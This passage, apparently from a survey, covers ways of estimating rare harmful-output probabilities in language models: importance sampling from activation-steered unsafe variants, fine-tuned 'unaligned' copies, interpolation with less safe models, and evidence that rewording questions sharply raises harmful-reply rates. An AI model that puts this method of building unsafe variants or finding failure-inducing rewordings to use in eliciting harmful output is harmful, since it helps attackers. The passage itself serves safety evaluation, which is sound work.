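A factor of 10 is a large error for a release decision, but a developer can still use the forecast to anticipate a failure that hasn't occurred in any test. The method assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distribution changes, as it would if attackers learned which requests worked.

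### Rare failures from a fixed starting state

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the query fixed and varied only the reply. They asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

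To estimate these probabilities with fewer replies, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it:

**P(failure | h) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(reply | h) / q(reply | h)] × failure(reply)**

where *p* is the original model's probability for the reply and *q* is the unsafe version's. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

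The same study shows why a precise estimate for one starting state may be of limited use. The researchers had another model reword each question in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful reply to one question was about 5 in a trillion, but for one rewording it was 0.15%. The smaller figure is far too small for their check with 10,000 replies to confirm, but plain sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful replies much sooner.

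Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also fixed the prompt but trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. For some events with probabilities below one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The events were appearances of particular tokens, which are easier to check for than harmful behavior. With 128 replies from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such rare events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

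A tester can interpolate between a model and a less safe version of it by mixing their scores for the possible next tokens at each step, rather than sampling from the less safe version alone. The tester measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at settings where compliance is fairly common, then extends the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate has fallen roughly in a straight line as the mixture moved toward the original, but it may not do so for other models or behaviors.

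In a test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, interpolation needed up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling to distinguish requests the model sometimes obeyed from those it never obeyed in 100,000 tries. The test measured how well interpolation sorts requests, not how accurately it estimates the rate at which the model obeys them. Interpolation could miss failures that the less safe version rarely produces, because mixing in that version would do little to make them more common.

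*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. It allocates more of the sampling budget to partly written replies that seem to be heading toward the rare event.

Checking any of these methods is expensive. *PosteriorBench* (2026) generated 50 million replies to each of 20 WildChat prompts, using a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, and looked for seven simple behaviors, such as using a profane word. Repeating this for a serious failure in a leading commercial model would cost far more, so the accuracy of these methods on such models is largely unknown.

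To estimate an overall failure rate with plain sampling, a tester should normally generate one reply from each of many starting conversations. If a model always fails in 1% of conversations and never in the rest, ten replies from each of 100 conversations give no more information than one reply from each. Repeated replies are more useful once the tester has found a risky starting conversation and wants to know how often it leads to a failure.
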